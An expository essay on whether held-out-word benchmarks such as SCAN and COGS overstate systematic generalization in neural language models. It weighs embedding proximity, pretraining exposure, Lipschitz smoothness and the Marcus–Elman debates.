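# Held-out words, embedding proximity and the overstatement of systematic generalization in language models

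## What a held-out-word test measures

Systematic generalization is the ability to apply a learned rule correctly to combinations of parts that did not appear in training. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2018) illustrates it with a made-up verb, "to dax". A person who learns the verb and already knows "twice" immediately understands "dax twice". Neural network researchers have long disputed whether language models can do the same. The most common test is to keep a word out of nearly all the training examples, then check whether the trained model handles it correctly in constructions where it did not appear during training.

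A high score on such a test looks like evidence that the model has learned a rule. Some critics think the score overstates what the model has learned, because the withheld word usually resembles words that training covered in full, and the model represents it with similar numbers. Others answer that generalizing by resemblance is legitimate. A third group objects that the withheld word may be common in the enormous body of text that modern models train on before the experiment starts. These positions are hard to compare without knowing how the tests work and in what sense their items are new.

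### From "John loves Mary" to degrees of novelty

The dispute goes back to 1988, when Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn published an argument about the architecture of the mind. They observed that people who understand "John loves Mary" also understand "Mary loves John". In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, a survey of how researchers test for this property, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) give its general form: anyone who can understand a statement aRb, where R is a relation between the objects a and b, can necessarily understand bRa.

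Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted this with learning a language from a phrase book. A traveller can memorize one entry without knowing the next, but no native speaker's knowledge has gaps of that sort. Their explanation was that the two sentences have the same parts, arranged by the same grammar, and that each word means roughly the same thing in both. They argued likewise that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, so mental representations must also have parts that recombine. The neural networks of the time learned statistical associations and had no such parts built in. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that these networks could not explain the human mind unless they implemented a system of recombinable symbols.

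Their claim was about representations, but a test score measures behaviour, and Vegner and colleagues complain that the literature conflates the two. A model can answer correctly without using a rule, so its answers are good evidence of a rule only if the task can't be solved in an easier way. Most of the dispute over held-out words is about whether it can.

Robert Hadley, a computer scientist, turned the argument into a question about learning by asking how much the test sentences differ from the training sentences. In *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, Hadley (1992) distinguished three grades of systematicity, which he restated in 1994 in the paper that later work usually cites.

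*Weak systematicity* is the ability to handle new sentences in which every word appears in a position it occupied in training. A system trained on "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim" should handle "Mary loves John", because Mary has already appeared as a subject and John as an object.

*Quasi-systematicity* extends this to sentences inside sentences, such as "Bob knows that Mary saw Tom", but the training data must still include "Tom" as the object of some simple sentence.

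*Strong systematicity* requires a system to handle a word in a grammatical position that the word never occupied in training. In Hadley's example, a child at the zoo hears her mother say "this is an otter" and soon afterwards remarks that this otter is chasing the other one. She uses "otter" as a subject without ever having heard it as one. Hadley took such cases to show that people are strongly systematic.

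In 1992 Hadley did not require embedded sentences for the strong grade. By 1993 he did, in a formulation that *Can Connectionist Models Exhibit Non-Classical Structure Sensitivity?* (Niklasson and van Gelder, 1994) quotes in full. Some current benchmarks contain no embedded sentences, so they can only test the earlier version. Both versions are based on the positions in which a word has occurred. Neither takes into account how similar a new word is to words that have occurred in every position, although the child at the zoo presumably already knew similar words such as "dog" and "cat".

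### SCAN: "jump" and "jump twice"

Lake and Baroni built the best-known held-out-word test. Their dataset, SCAN, pairs commands in a tiny fragment of English with sequences of actions. The commands use 13 words, and the six actions are JUMP, WALK, RUN, LOOK, LTURN (turn left) and RTURN (turn right). A fixed set of rules translates each command into its actions. In the table, *u* stands for any of the four verbs "walk", "look", "run" and "jump", and *x* and *y* can also stand for longer phrases. The rules for "right" mirror those for "left".

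| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| *u* left | LTURN *u* |
| *u* opposite left | LTURN LTURN *u* |
| *u* around left | LTURN *u* LTURN *u* LTURN *u* LTURN *u* |
| *x* twice | *x* *x* |
| *x* thrice | *x* *x* *x* |
| *x* and *y* | *x* *y* |
| *x* after *y* | *y* *x* |

The command "jump around left after jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, followed by four repetitions of LTURN JUMP. A learner that knows the rules and knows that "jump" means JUMP can work this out without having seen the command or anything close to it.

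The grammar has no recursion, so the number of commands is finite. Each of the four verbs other than "turn" forms seven phrases (alone, or with "left" or "right" in the plain, "opposite" and "around" forms). "Turn" forms six, for 34 in all. Each phrase can be used alone or with "twice" or "thrice", which gives 102. A command is either one of these 102 or two of them joined by "and" or "after", so the total is 102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910.

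Lake and Baroni split these commands into training and test sets in several ways. One split is random, with 80% of the commands for training. Another trains on commands with short action sequences and tests on those with long ones. The held-out-word split trains the model on every command without "jump", plus the single command "jump". By the same counting, that makes 13,204 distinct commands. The test consists of the other 7,706 commands that contain "jump", such as "jump twice". To make sure that the network learned the word, Lake and Baroni repeated the bare command until it made up about a tenth of all training presentations. The model has to write out the whole action sequence, so it has almost no chance of succeeding by guessing.

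A parallel version of the test holds out "turn left" instead of "jump". Its action, LTURN, still appears throughout the training data, because commands such as "walk left" and "run around left" require it. In the "jump" split, the action JUMP occurs only as the answer to the bare command, so the model has no examples of either the word or the action in context.

The training data show "walk", "run" and "look" in exactly the constructions that "jump" would appear in. But they never indicate that "jump" belongs with these three verbs, and Baroni (2019), in *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks*, grants that a learner could reasonably conclude that it doesn't. A word that only ever occurs alone might be a different sort of word. Baroni describes a later split, by Loula and colleagues, that addresses this problem. Its training data use "right" in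 every construction except with "around", so the learner gets ample evidence that "right" works like "left" before it has to interpret "around right".

Vegner and colleagues place these splits on Hadley's scale. They suspect that the random split tests only weak systematicity, since even a small random sample probably contains most words in most positions. Longer sequences require at least quasi-systematicity. The "jump" split aims to test strong systematicity, except for recursion.

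### COGS: the hedgehog as object

SCAN covers very little of English. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, applied the same idea to a much larger fragment. Here the task is semantic parsing: the model reads a sentence and writes a logical formula that states who did what to whom. For "A hedgehog ate the cake" the formula is

*cake(x₄); hedgehog(x₁) AND eat.agent(x₂, x₁) AND eat.theme(x₂, x₄)

The subscripts give word positions, counting from zero, and the asterisk marks a noun preceded by "the". The formula describes an eating event, x₂, whose agent is the hedgehog and whose theme, the thing affected, is the cake.

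In the training set, "hedgehog" occurs only as a subject. In the test set it occurs as an object, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog", and the model must put it in the theme slot. "Cockroach" occurs only as an object in training and as a subject in the test. Other words, such as "shark" and the name "Paula", appear in training only as isolated entries paired with their meanings, much like "jump" in SCAN, and in full sentences in the test. Kim and Linzen also withheld verb forms, so training includes "blessed" in the active voice but not in the passive, which the test uses in "A muffin was blessed".

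For each case that depends on a particular word, Kim and Linzen's 24,155 training examples include only one from which to generalize (they also made a version with 100). The test set covers 21 cases of generalization, with 1,000 sentences each, and some of these cases don't involve held-out words. In two of them, for instance, the test sentences contain clauses or phrases nested more deeply than any in training, though every word is familiar. Kim and Linzen call that structural generalization and the hedgehog kind lexical generalization. The argument about resemblance concerns only the lexical kind. Vegner and colleagues count all of COGS as a test of strong systematicity. The hedgehog case fits Hadley's definition exactly, since it puts a known word in a position it has never occupied.

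### Embeddings and cosine similarity

A neural network computes with numbers, so it first replaces each word, or fragment of a word (a token), with a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) called its embedding. "Jump" lies near "walk" if their vectors are similar. The vectors are random in a new network, and training adjusts them along with the network's other parameters. Words that occur in the same contexts tend to receive similar adjustments, so they tend to end up with similar vectors.

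The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors **u** and **v**:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v})=\frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries. The denominator is the product of their lengths, and dividing by it means that only direction affects the result. A cosine of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96; for (3, 4) and (−4, 3) it is 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries. No universal threshold separates "near" from "far", so a cosine is mainly useful for comparison with other pairs in the same model.

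Lake and Baroni took the cosine of vectors from deeper inside the network. They compared whole commands, using the network's state after it had read the last word. This measures how the network treats "jump" as a command, which may differ from how close the embedding of the word "jump" is to that of "walk". Writers sometimes confuse the two measures when they make claims about embedding proximity.

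In a network trained only on SCAN, the embedding of "jump" changes only when "jump" is in the input, where it always appears alone. The word's contexts therefore don't move its embedding towards that of "walk". A modern language model has already been trained on text that uses "jump" in many other contexts.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Most current models learn in two stages. In pretraining, the network typically learns to predict each word in a very large collection of text from the words before it. In fine-tuning, researchers train the same network further on a smaller dataset for a particular task, such as SCAN or COGS.

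The designers of both benchmarks used networks without pretraining, so anything withheld from the training set was new to those networks. Later researchers, among them Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, ran pretrained models on the same splits. For these models, the split controls only the fine-tuning data, not the pretraining data. Any large English corpus will have "hedgehog" as the object of a verb, even if COGS withholds that use from its training set. If the held-out words also occur in the pretraining text, the test is invalid. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022) named this problem in their title, *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, and *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) discusses it in a comparison of several benchmarks. Vegner and colleagues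 would go further and limit claims of strong systematicity to models whose training data the researcher controls.

Pretraining can spoil the test in two ways, though. The model may have already seen the word in the position that the test treats as new, which is lexical exposure. Pretraining also gives the word an embedding near those of related words, and this embedding proximity could help the model even if it had never seen the word in that position. The same text produces both, so a high score from an ordinary pretrained model is not enough to separate their effects. In SCAN, a model that has seen "jump twice" in ordinary English has still not seen the translation JUMP JUMP, unless its corpus includes the SCAN files, which Lake and Baroni put on a public website.

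### Three kinds of novelty

Studies of systematic generalization use "unseen" in quite different senses. In the mildest sense, an unseen item is a new combination of words that all appeared in training in their full range of usual positions. SCAN's random split and Hadley's weak systematicity both involve unseen items of this kind.

A primitive is a basic unit that the rules combine, such as a verb. The model has seen a held-out primitive, such as "jump" or "hedgehog", only alone or in a narrow range of contexts, but it knows every other word in the test well. Some of those other words are closely related to the held-out word, which is why tests of this kind are accused of inflating scores.

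The third possibility is a test vocabulary that shares nothing with the training vocabulary. *Decomposing Extrapolative Problem Solving*, a study of navigation on artificial maps, illustrates this with a person who learns to walk shortest paths in New York and then uses the same rule with a map of Paris to find the way there, though none of the street corners are the same. Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), who also study shortest paths in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, call success on unseen maps spatial transfer. If the training and test maps are disjoint, meaning that they share no nodes, the model cannot succeed by treating a new node as a stand-in for a familiar neighbour on the same map.

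In 1994, Niklasson and van Gelder wanted a small network to handle logical formulas containing a symbol, *s*, that was absent from its training. They thought it unreasonable to give the network no information about the symbol, which would be like expecting a person to use the word "zork" without knowing whether it is a noun or a verb. So they used a separate network to construct a vector for *s* that encoded its membership in the same class as the familiar symbols *p*, *q* and *r*.

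## The argument that tests within one domain score too high

In the same year, Hadley objected to the symbol *s* because its vector happened to lie between those of *p* and *q*, on which Niklasson and van Gelder had trained their network. *Constituent similarity and systematicity* (Phillips, 2000) lists this among several complaints that led Hadley to call the experiment a borderline case of strong systematicity.

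In a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, Tong and colleagues make a similar complaint about language tests in general. They say natural language rarely allows a test set truly disjoint from the training set. Researchers usually hold out primitives from within one domain instead. Tong and colleagues think this can produce "overly optimistic estimates", because words with similar meanings, such as "run" and "walk", may have embeddings close together. They consider disjoint maps a more faithful measure.

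The paper makes this argument in three sentences describing its setup. It cites no supporting study, measures no distances between word embeddings, and runs no held-out-word test for comparison. Its experiments measure how well models do on disjoint maps, not how much other tests inflate scores, so for now the claim rests on reasoning alone.

### The steps of the argument

Tong and colleagues leave the steps implicit. They can be filled in like this:

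1. A network's output varies smoothly with its input vectors, so a small change in an embedding makes only a small change in the output.
2. The embedding of the held-out word lies near those of words that training showed in the construction being tested.
3. The network will therefore handle the held-out word much as it handles the neighbouring words, even if it has learned no general rule.
4. A network that had learned the rule would give the same answers.

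If all four are true, a high score doesn't distinguish the two networks, and anyone who takes it as proof of a rule is overestimating the model.

The argument is about pretrained models. In a network trained only on SCAN, nothing moves the embedding of "jump" towards that of "walk", so the two can't be assumed to be close.

Smoothness was presented as an advantage of neural language models from early on. *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and Vincent, 2000) described a network that learns a vector for each word and computes the probability of the next word from those vectors. The standard method at the time, the trigram model, counted sequences of up to three words and could not represent similarity between words. A network trained on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" should also assign a high probability to "A dog was running in a room", because each new word has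 a vector similar to that of the word it replaces. The paper includes "walking" and "running" among its examples of similar words.

The best system built by Bengio and colleagues reached a perplexity of 258 on a corpus of about 1.2 million English words, against 348 for the trigram model. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better.) They believed the improvement came mainly from the learned vectors. These models were therefore built to carry behaviour over from one word to similar words, and the critics' complaint is about what a test score proves.

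### What smoothness guarantees

The usual way to make the smoothness premise exact is a Lipschitz bound. Let **e** be the embedding of a trained word and **e′** that of the held-out word, and let *f* be one of the network's outputs, such as the probability of a particular action, with the rest of the command fixed. Then

$$|f(\mathbf{e}')-f(\mathbf{e})|\le L\,\lVert\mathbf{e}'-\mathbf{e}\rVert$$

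The right-hand side is the distance between the embeddings times a constant, *L*, that is the same for every pair of inputs. If *L* is 2 and the embeddings are 0.1 apart, the two probabilities differ by at most 0.2.

This is only an upper limit on how much the outputs can differ. It doesn't imply that distant words get different outputs, and a network that has learned a rule can satisfy it while handling distant words perfectly. It also guarantees little about near words unless *L* times the distance is small. The distance here is Euclidean rather than cosine, but for vectors of length 1 both order pairs of words the same way, because the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos.

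Nearly all current language models are transformers, which use self-attention to pass information between positions in the text. No finite *L* holds for self-attention if the input vectors can be arbitrarily large. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) treats this as a minor limitation in practice, since the set of possible inputs is finite and therefore bounded. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) argues that each component of the transformer has a finite constant once the inputs are bounded, although the constant for self-attention grows with the square root of the length of the text.

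So a finite *L* exists, but it may be too large to be useful. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained transformers while keeping *L* under a known limit. A model with 145 million parameters and a limit below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to raise the limit to 10²⁶⁴. With a constant that large, two embeddings a billionth apart could produce completely different outputs without violating the bound.

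That figure is a worst case, since the exact constant is very hard to compute. Newhouse and colleagues also found that the model operated far from the worst case. Its largest internal value over a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. Real language models may well be smooth across the words that matter for a test, but this has to be measured because the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

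### A predictor with no rule

Suppose embeddings have only two entries. The training data includes commands that combine "twice" with "walk", at (1, 0), and with "look", at (0.8, 0.6). The held-out word "run" is at (0.96, 0.28), and another new verb, unrelated in meaning, is at (0, −1). All four vectors have length 1.

A simple predictor classifies a word as repeatable if its average cosine similarity to the two trained verbs is above 0.5.

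| New word | Cosine with "walk" | Cosine with "look" | Average | Repeatable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "run" | 0.96 | 0.936 | 0.948 | yes |
| distant verb | 0 | −0.6 | −0.3 | no |

The predictor is right about "run" even though it contains no rule about verbs. It gives "run" a higher average than "walk" or "look" (0.9 each) because "run" lies between them, much as *s* lay between *p* and *q*. A test that holds out only "run" gives the predictor 100%, which is accurate for "run" but misleading about verbs in general. If the test also includes the distant verb, and that verb is repeatable too, the score drops to 50%.

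The bound can be calculated here too. For vectors of length 1, the average is 0.9 times the first entry plus 0.3 times the second, so *L* is √(0.9² + 0.3²), or about 0.95. "Run" is 0.283 away from "walk", so its average can differ from walk's 0.9 by at most 0.27, which keeps it at 0.63 or higher, above the threshold. The distant verb is 1.41 away, so its average can differ by up to 1.34, and the bound allows either answer. The predictor rejects that verb because of its formula, and a different predictor with the same *L* might accept it. If *L* were 10, the bound would not determine the answer even for "run".

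### Why closeness alone predicts WALK WALK

SCAN requires a network to produce a sequence of actions rather than a yes-or-no answer. If a network treats "run" as nearly the same input as "walk", its answer to "run twice" should be nearly the same as its answer to "walk twice", which is WALK WALK. The correct answer is RUN RUN. The closeness of the two words can explain why the network treats "run" as a verb and produces two actions, but not why it produces the right ones. For that, the network also needs a mapping from "run" to RUN, and it has to use that mapping in a construction where it has never seen the word. The bare command "run" in SCAN's training set provides the mapping but doesn't show its use with "twice".

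This is the main weakness of the argument, and the numbers make it worse. Let *f* be the probability that the first action is WALK. A network that gets both commands right has *f* near 1 for "walk" and near 0 for "run", although the embeddings are only 0.283 apart. *L* must then be at least 1/0.283, or about 3.5. With an *L* that large, the bound allows any probability for "run", so a single bound on the outputs cannot explain why a network this sensitive passed the test.

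A critic can repair the argument by splitting the task in two. Perhaps the network ignores the difference between "run" and "walk" when it determines the number of actions, but uses that difference when it chooses the action. The closeness of the two words' embeddings would then explain the correct repetition, and training on the bare command "run" would explain the choice of RUN. I find this version the most plausible. But a critic who adopts it concedes that the network keeps the two kinds of information apart and recombines them correctly, which is a large part of what a rule is supposed to do. The remaining disagreement is about whether the recombination still works for a word whose embedding is far from that of every trained verb.

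The argument applies more strongly to some tests than to others. If the right answer is the same for every verb, as when a model only has to accept or reject a sentence, the model could get full marks just because the held-out verb's embedding is close to those of other verbs. That closeness would get it almost no marks on SCAN and COGS, where the answer has to include the held-out word's own action or name.

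An embedding can also help in ways that have nothing to do with closeness. Phillips considers a network that is given "John painted the chair red" and must answer "What colour is the chair?" The network uses the same vectors for input and output. If all the colours are patterns over the same few units, training on some colours fixes the weights for the rest, so the network can answer with a colour it was never trained on in this task.

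The same thing happens in the two-entry example. If a linear network, which only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up, is trained to return "walk" and "look" unchanged, those two vectors determine all its weights. It therefore returns every vector in the plane unchanged, including the distant verb at (0, −1). The new word's distance doesn't matter in this case because the word varies along dimensions that training covered.

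Phillips doesn't think this can explain how people generalize. Someone who knows mango only as a fruit can hear that John painted the chair mango and say what colour the chair is. If the network's vector for "mango" uses none of the units for colours, the weights the network needs for this task have not been trained.

### Marcus's training space

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had based a more general argument on untrained units. *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (Marcus, 1998) describes each input to a network as a list of features that are either on or off. An input lies inside the *training space* if each of its feature values occurred in training, even if the combination is new, and outside it otherwise. After training on 101 and 011, for example, 111 is inside. Marcus claimed that the standard networks of the time could generalize inside this space but could not extend certain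 rules beyond it.

Marcus trained a network to copy ten-digit binary numbers, using only even numbers, so the last digit was always 0. When given odd numbers, the network turned the final 1 into a 0. Changing the number of hidden units or layers, the learning rate or the order of the examples made no difference. Marcus grants that the network's answer fits the training data, since no example ended in 1, but people generalize differently. Given a shorter version of the problem, with five digits, they consistently answered 11111 with 11111.

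The explanation lies in back-propagation, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights after each error. For the connection from unit *a* to output unit *j*, the change in weight is

$$\Delta w_{aj}=\eta\,(t_j-y_j)\,y_j(1-y_j)\,x_a$$

where η is the learning rate, *t*ⱼ the target, *y*ⱼ the actual output and *x*ₐ the activation of unit *a*. If *a* is an input unit that is always off, *x*ₐ is zero and its connections never change. The formula also contains nothing about the targets or activations of the other output units. Learning to copy the first nine digits therefore does not teach the tenth output unit to copy the tenth digit. Hidden layers do not get around this, because each output unit must still learn its own connections to the last hidden layer.

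Marcus found the same failure with words. He trained a simple recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time and predicts the next word, on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip". When the network then read "a blicket is a", it did not predict "blicket". In some runs it predicted "rose" or "tulip", the same kind of mistake as WALK WALK, and in others it predicted no word strongly.

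Training Marcus's network on "the bee sniffs the blicket" first didn't help. According to Marcus, an item is inside the training space only if training covered it *for the function in question*. A held-out primitive can therefore be familiar and still lie outside that space. In SCAN, training includes "jump" as a bare command but never shows it being repeated. If a modern network answers "jump twice" correctly, either its representation of "jump" shares something useful with those of trained verbs, or it has a way of applying the rule that Marcus's networks lacked. The dispute over held-out words is largely about which explanation is right.

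Marcus had considered the first possibility. If each word is represented as a set of features, a new word may consist entirely of features that training covered, and so fall inside the training space. Marcus doubted that this would work in general. For example, if "rose" has the features *rose* and *flower*, and "lilac" has *lilac* and *flower*, a network trained on "a rose is a rose" would complete "a lilac is a" with the category feature *flower* but leave out *lilac*, the feature that identifies the word.

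Marcus argued that if someone found a set of features that made a network generalize correctly, the success would be due to the features rather than the network. Critics of held-out-word tests now make much the same point about pretrained embeddings.

Another of Marcus's experiments shows how a good score can mislead. He trained a simple recurrent network on four sentences, in which John and Bill each love Mary and Susan. Given the new fragment "John blickets", the network activated "Mary" and "Susan" to about 0.70 each, far above any other word, as a person might. Marcus then trained it further on "John blickets Susan". The activation of "Susan" rose, but that of "Mary" gradually fell. Marcus says a person who hears that sentence becomes no less willing to accept "John blickets Mary". The network had treated the two names alike because it had learned them in the same contexts. It had not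 grouped them into a class in which training on one name would carry over to the other, and a test before the further training would not have revealed this.

The example isn't conclusive, because a network trained to predict the next word should assign a higher probability to "Susan" after repeated exposure to "John blickets Susan". A drop in the score for "Mary" may mean that the word has become less likely, not that the sentence has become ungrammatical. Still, the second stage separates two explanations that the first score could not, and few held-out-word tests include a similar stage.

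Marcus complained in 1998 that researchers reported how well their networks generalized inside the training space and rarely, if ever, tested them outside it. Tong and colleagues' remark about "run" and "walk" is close to that complaint, but Marcus's proof doesn't extend to it. Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, says that such networks can represent the copying rule but have trouble learning it. The result also depends on how the network encodes its inputs. If one unit represents a whole number by its activation, the network can learn to copy from a few examples and then copy any number.

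Modern embeddings don't fit the on-or-off scheme either. Their entries are continuous, and each typically has some non-zero value for every word, so a new word rarely depends on a unit that training left untouched. The critics therefore ask how far a word is from the training space instead of whether it is inside or outside. They also expect less to go wrong than Marcus, who predicted failure outside the training space. In contrast to his prediction, the transformers that Tong and colleagues trained found shortest paths on disjoint maps, whose nodes had appeared only in pretraining.

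## The argument that generalizing by similarity is legitimate

A child who hears "they dax every morning" can tell that "dax" is a verb, and then treats it like other verbs. However she does this, "dax" must come to resemble "walk" and "run" in the ways that matter to grammar, or her rules for verbs could not apply to it. For a network, learning that a word is a verb means coming to represent it with vectors like those of other verbs. On this view, the similarity that critics treat as a leak is how a network applies a rule to a new word.

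The defence covers only similarity in the respect that the rule depends on. "Jump" and "leap" both describe leaving the ground, but that has no bearing on how "twice" modifies either word. Whether the defence applies therefore depends largely on where a word's closeness to other words comes from.

### Elman's missing object

Jeffrey Elman, who devised the simple recurrent network, made this case in a 1998 reply to Marcus, *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*. He points out that "generalizing outside the training space" can mean two things. The first is responding to a feature that never varied in training. Elman thinks failure here is harmless, because animals fail too. For example, cats reared without horizontal stripes do not develop the neurons that detect them. The second is using a familiar word in a new position, which Hadley calls strong systematicity.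 Elman considers this important and argues that networks can do it.

Elman built a small artificial language with 1,030 possible sentences. Some of its nouns were so rare that a random sample would need about half a million sentences to include every possibility, so it was easy to find a corpus of 1,000 sentences in which "boy" was never the object of a verb. He trained a network on this corpus to predict each next word, to see whether it would predict "boy" after "the girl talks to". In this language, only human nouns can follow "talk to".

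After 1,000 and 5,000 training trials, Elman's network predicted other human nouns much more strongly than "boy". By 10,000 trials it predicted "boy" as well. Each word had its own input unit, so no word resembled another at the start, and the resemblance had to come from shared contexts. Like "girl" and "Bob", "boy" occurred as the subject of "eat" and "give" but never of "chase", which takes only animal subjects in this language. When Elman clustered the network's internal states, "boy" fell among the other human nouns.

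This explanation is incomplete because the clusters describe the network's state after it has *read* "boy", while the test is whether it *predicts* "boy". Prediction depends on the output unit's own connections, as Marcus had stressed, and Elman doesn't trace how the connections for "boy" came to behave like the rest. The result still counts against the claim that simple recurrent networks cannot put a word in a new position.

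When Elman continued training on the same corpus, the network stopped predicting "boy" as an object. He considers this sensible. If a rare word never appears in some position, the gap may be an accident, but if a common word never does, it may be ungrammatical there. In English, for example, "she melted the ice" is grammatical but "she disappeared the ice" is not.

Because of this retreat, the score on a held-out-word test can depend on when training stops. The retreat also makes SCAN look like a peculiar test. Lake and Baroni repeated the bare command so often that "jump" became a very common word that never appeared in any other context. By Elman's reasoning, a good learner should hesitate to use such a word anywhere else.

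### Earned and inherited closeness

Elman separates similarity of form ("who you look like") from similarity of behaviour ("who you hang out with"). A related distinction applies to pretrained models. A word's closeness to other words is *earned* if it comes from evidence in the task about the word's role, as it did for "boy", and *inherited* if it comes from the word's meaning, before the task has supplied any evidence. For example, a pretrained model may start SCAN with "run" already near "walk" because ordinary English uses both for moving on foot.

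The defence is strongest for earned closeness, because a network that groups a word with the verbs based on how the task uses it has done the classifying that a rule requires. A network that relies on inherited closeness assumes that words with similar meanings behave alike. In English this is often true, but "melt" and "disappear" show that it can be false. If every held-out word in a test behaves like its neighbours in meaning, the test can't distinguish a network that has worked out the word's role from one that relied on this assumption.

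Pretraining moves the embedding of "run" towards that of "walk" by much the same process that moves "boy" towards "girl", so the two cases are hard to separate. A defender can fairly say that a model's knowledge of English verbs is just as real if the model learned it in pretraining rather than fine-tuning. But researchers usually read a SCAN score as a measure of what the model can infer from SCAN's own examples, and a model that already knew which words were verbs had less to infer.

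Some evidence suggests that shared contexts help. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) describes experiments in which Jabbar and colleagues broke the similarity between a test word's contexts and those of other words in its class, which made generalizing to the test word harder. Both sides would expect this result. A critic would take it as evidence that the score depends on resemblance, while a defender would say that a learner does worse with less evidence about a word's role.

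### How much evidence a fair test must supply

If a learner needs evidence about a word's role, its failure on a test that withholds that evidence proves little. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) formalized this idea in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*. They treat a task as a tree of functions, each of which takes the outputs of the functions below it. Their baseline learner is a set of lookup tables, one for each function. During training, it receives the correct value at every node of the tree and stores each combination of inputs with its output. A training set is fair if this learner can then perform the whole task correctly.

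Geiger and colleagues illustrate the condition with eight sentences of logic. T and F stand for true and false, ¬ reverses a value and ε leaves it unchanged. The arrow ⇒ means "if … then" and gives F only when its left side is T and its right side is F. Four sentences are for training:

- T ⇒ εF
- T ⇒ ¬F
- F ⇒ ¬T
- F ⇒ εT

To evaluate the test sentence T ⇒ ¬T, the learner first looks up ¬T and finds F, which it stored from the third training sentence. It then looks up T ⇒ F and finds F, which it stored from the first. The other three test sentences work the same way, so the split is fair. Without the third training sentence, the data would be equally consistent with negation turning everything into T, and no learner could know which meaning was intended.

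Whether SCAN's "jump" split is fair depends on what "twice" takes as its input. If the input is a particular action, the test is unfair because training never shows "twice" applied to JUMP, but if the input is simply *an action*, the test is fair because "walk twice" already covers the case. Moisio and colleagues read the fairness condition in this second, more generous way, so they consider it fair to put a new simple noun in a familiar role, since it has the same logical form as the nouns seen in that role during training.

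The generous reading assumes that the learner already treats JUMP and WALK as the same kind of thing, which is the similarity in dispute. This may be the best argument that generalizing by similarity is legitimate. Unless the learner groups "jump" with other words in some way, SCAN's training data don't determine what "jump twice" means, as Baroni in effect conceded.

Moisio and colleagues think the condition is too strict. They note that Geiger and colleagues define a property *sufficient* for fairness and then call it a minimal requirement, as if it were also necessary. Elman's simulation supports them, since the network predicted "boy" as an object, for which a lookup table would have no entry. Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, conclude that benchmarks like SCAN tend to underestimate networks'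 ability to generalize.

However, unfair data explain only some failures. Geiger and colleagues also built provably fair datasets in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Standard networks still failed to generalize as required. Only models designed for the task did well, and even those made mistakes.

### Seven-month-olds and "wo fe wo"

In 1999 the two sides argued over similarity with their roles reversed. Marcus and three colleagues had played seven-month-old infants two minutes of three-syllable sequences. Some infants heard an ABA pattern, such as "ga ti ga", and others an ABB pattern, such as "ga ti ti". The researchers then played both patterns with entirely new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", and measured how long the infants looked towards the sound. Fifteen of the 16 infants looked longer when they heard the unfamiliar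 pattern.

Two further experiments ruled out simpler explanations. One used syllables chosen so that the sequence of phonetic features, such as voiced and unvoiced consonants, gave no clue, and again 15 of 16 infants preferred the unfamiliar pattern. The other compared AAB with ABB, so that infants could not tell the patterns apart just by noticing a doubled syllable, and all 16 infants preferred the unfamiliar pattern. Marcus and his colleagues concluded that infants learn rules over variables, such as "the first item is the same as the third". A simple recurrent network failed the same task.

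James McClelland and David Plaut, both advocates of neural network models, replied that the new syllables might not have been new enough. A network generalizes to a new item if the item's representation overlaps with those of trained items, and the syllables could have overlapped in ways the experimenters had not controlled. For example, if some syllables were louder than others, an ABB sequence might be loud-soft-soft in both training and test, and an infant could learn that pattern without any rule about identity. McClelland and Plaut added that the overlap could also arise in internal representations the infant had learned, even if it was absent from the sound itself.

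This is essentially the objection that critics now raise against language models. Defenders of networks used it to deny that success on new items proved that infants had a rule, but they still regarded generalizing by overlap as a legitimate and powerful ability. These positions are consistent, because similarity can be a good basis for generalizing even if a success that it explains is poor evidence of anything more. Marcus agreed that these networks depend on overlap, but objected that people often have to generalize to items that don't overlap with what they have learned.

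Seidenberg and Elman built a network that did distinguish ABA from ABB sequences. According to Alhama and Zuidema (2019), in *A review of computational models of basic rule learning*, they first trained it on 120 syllables to report whether each syllable was the same as the one before, and then trained it to tell the two patterns apart. On new syllables, its output was at most 0.008 for ABA and at least 0.622 for ABB. Marcus objected that the rule was in the training signal, since whoever supplied the feedback had to apply "if x equals y, output 1, otherwise 0" to every pair. Seidenberg and Elman (1999), in *Networks are not 'hidden rules'*, replied that feedback that follows a rule does not put a rule inside the network.

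Alhama and Zuidema agree with Seidenberg and Elman on that point, but they doubt that the network is a good model of the infants. The infants received no feedback and heard only one of the two patterns before the test. It is also unclear where an infant would get a training signal for sameness.

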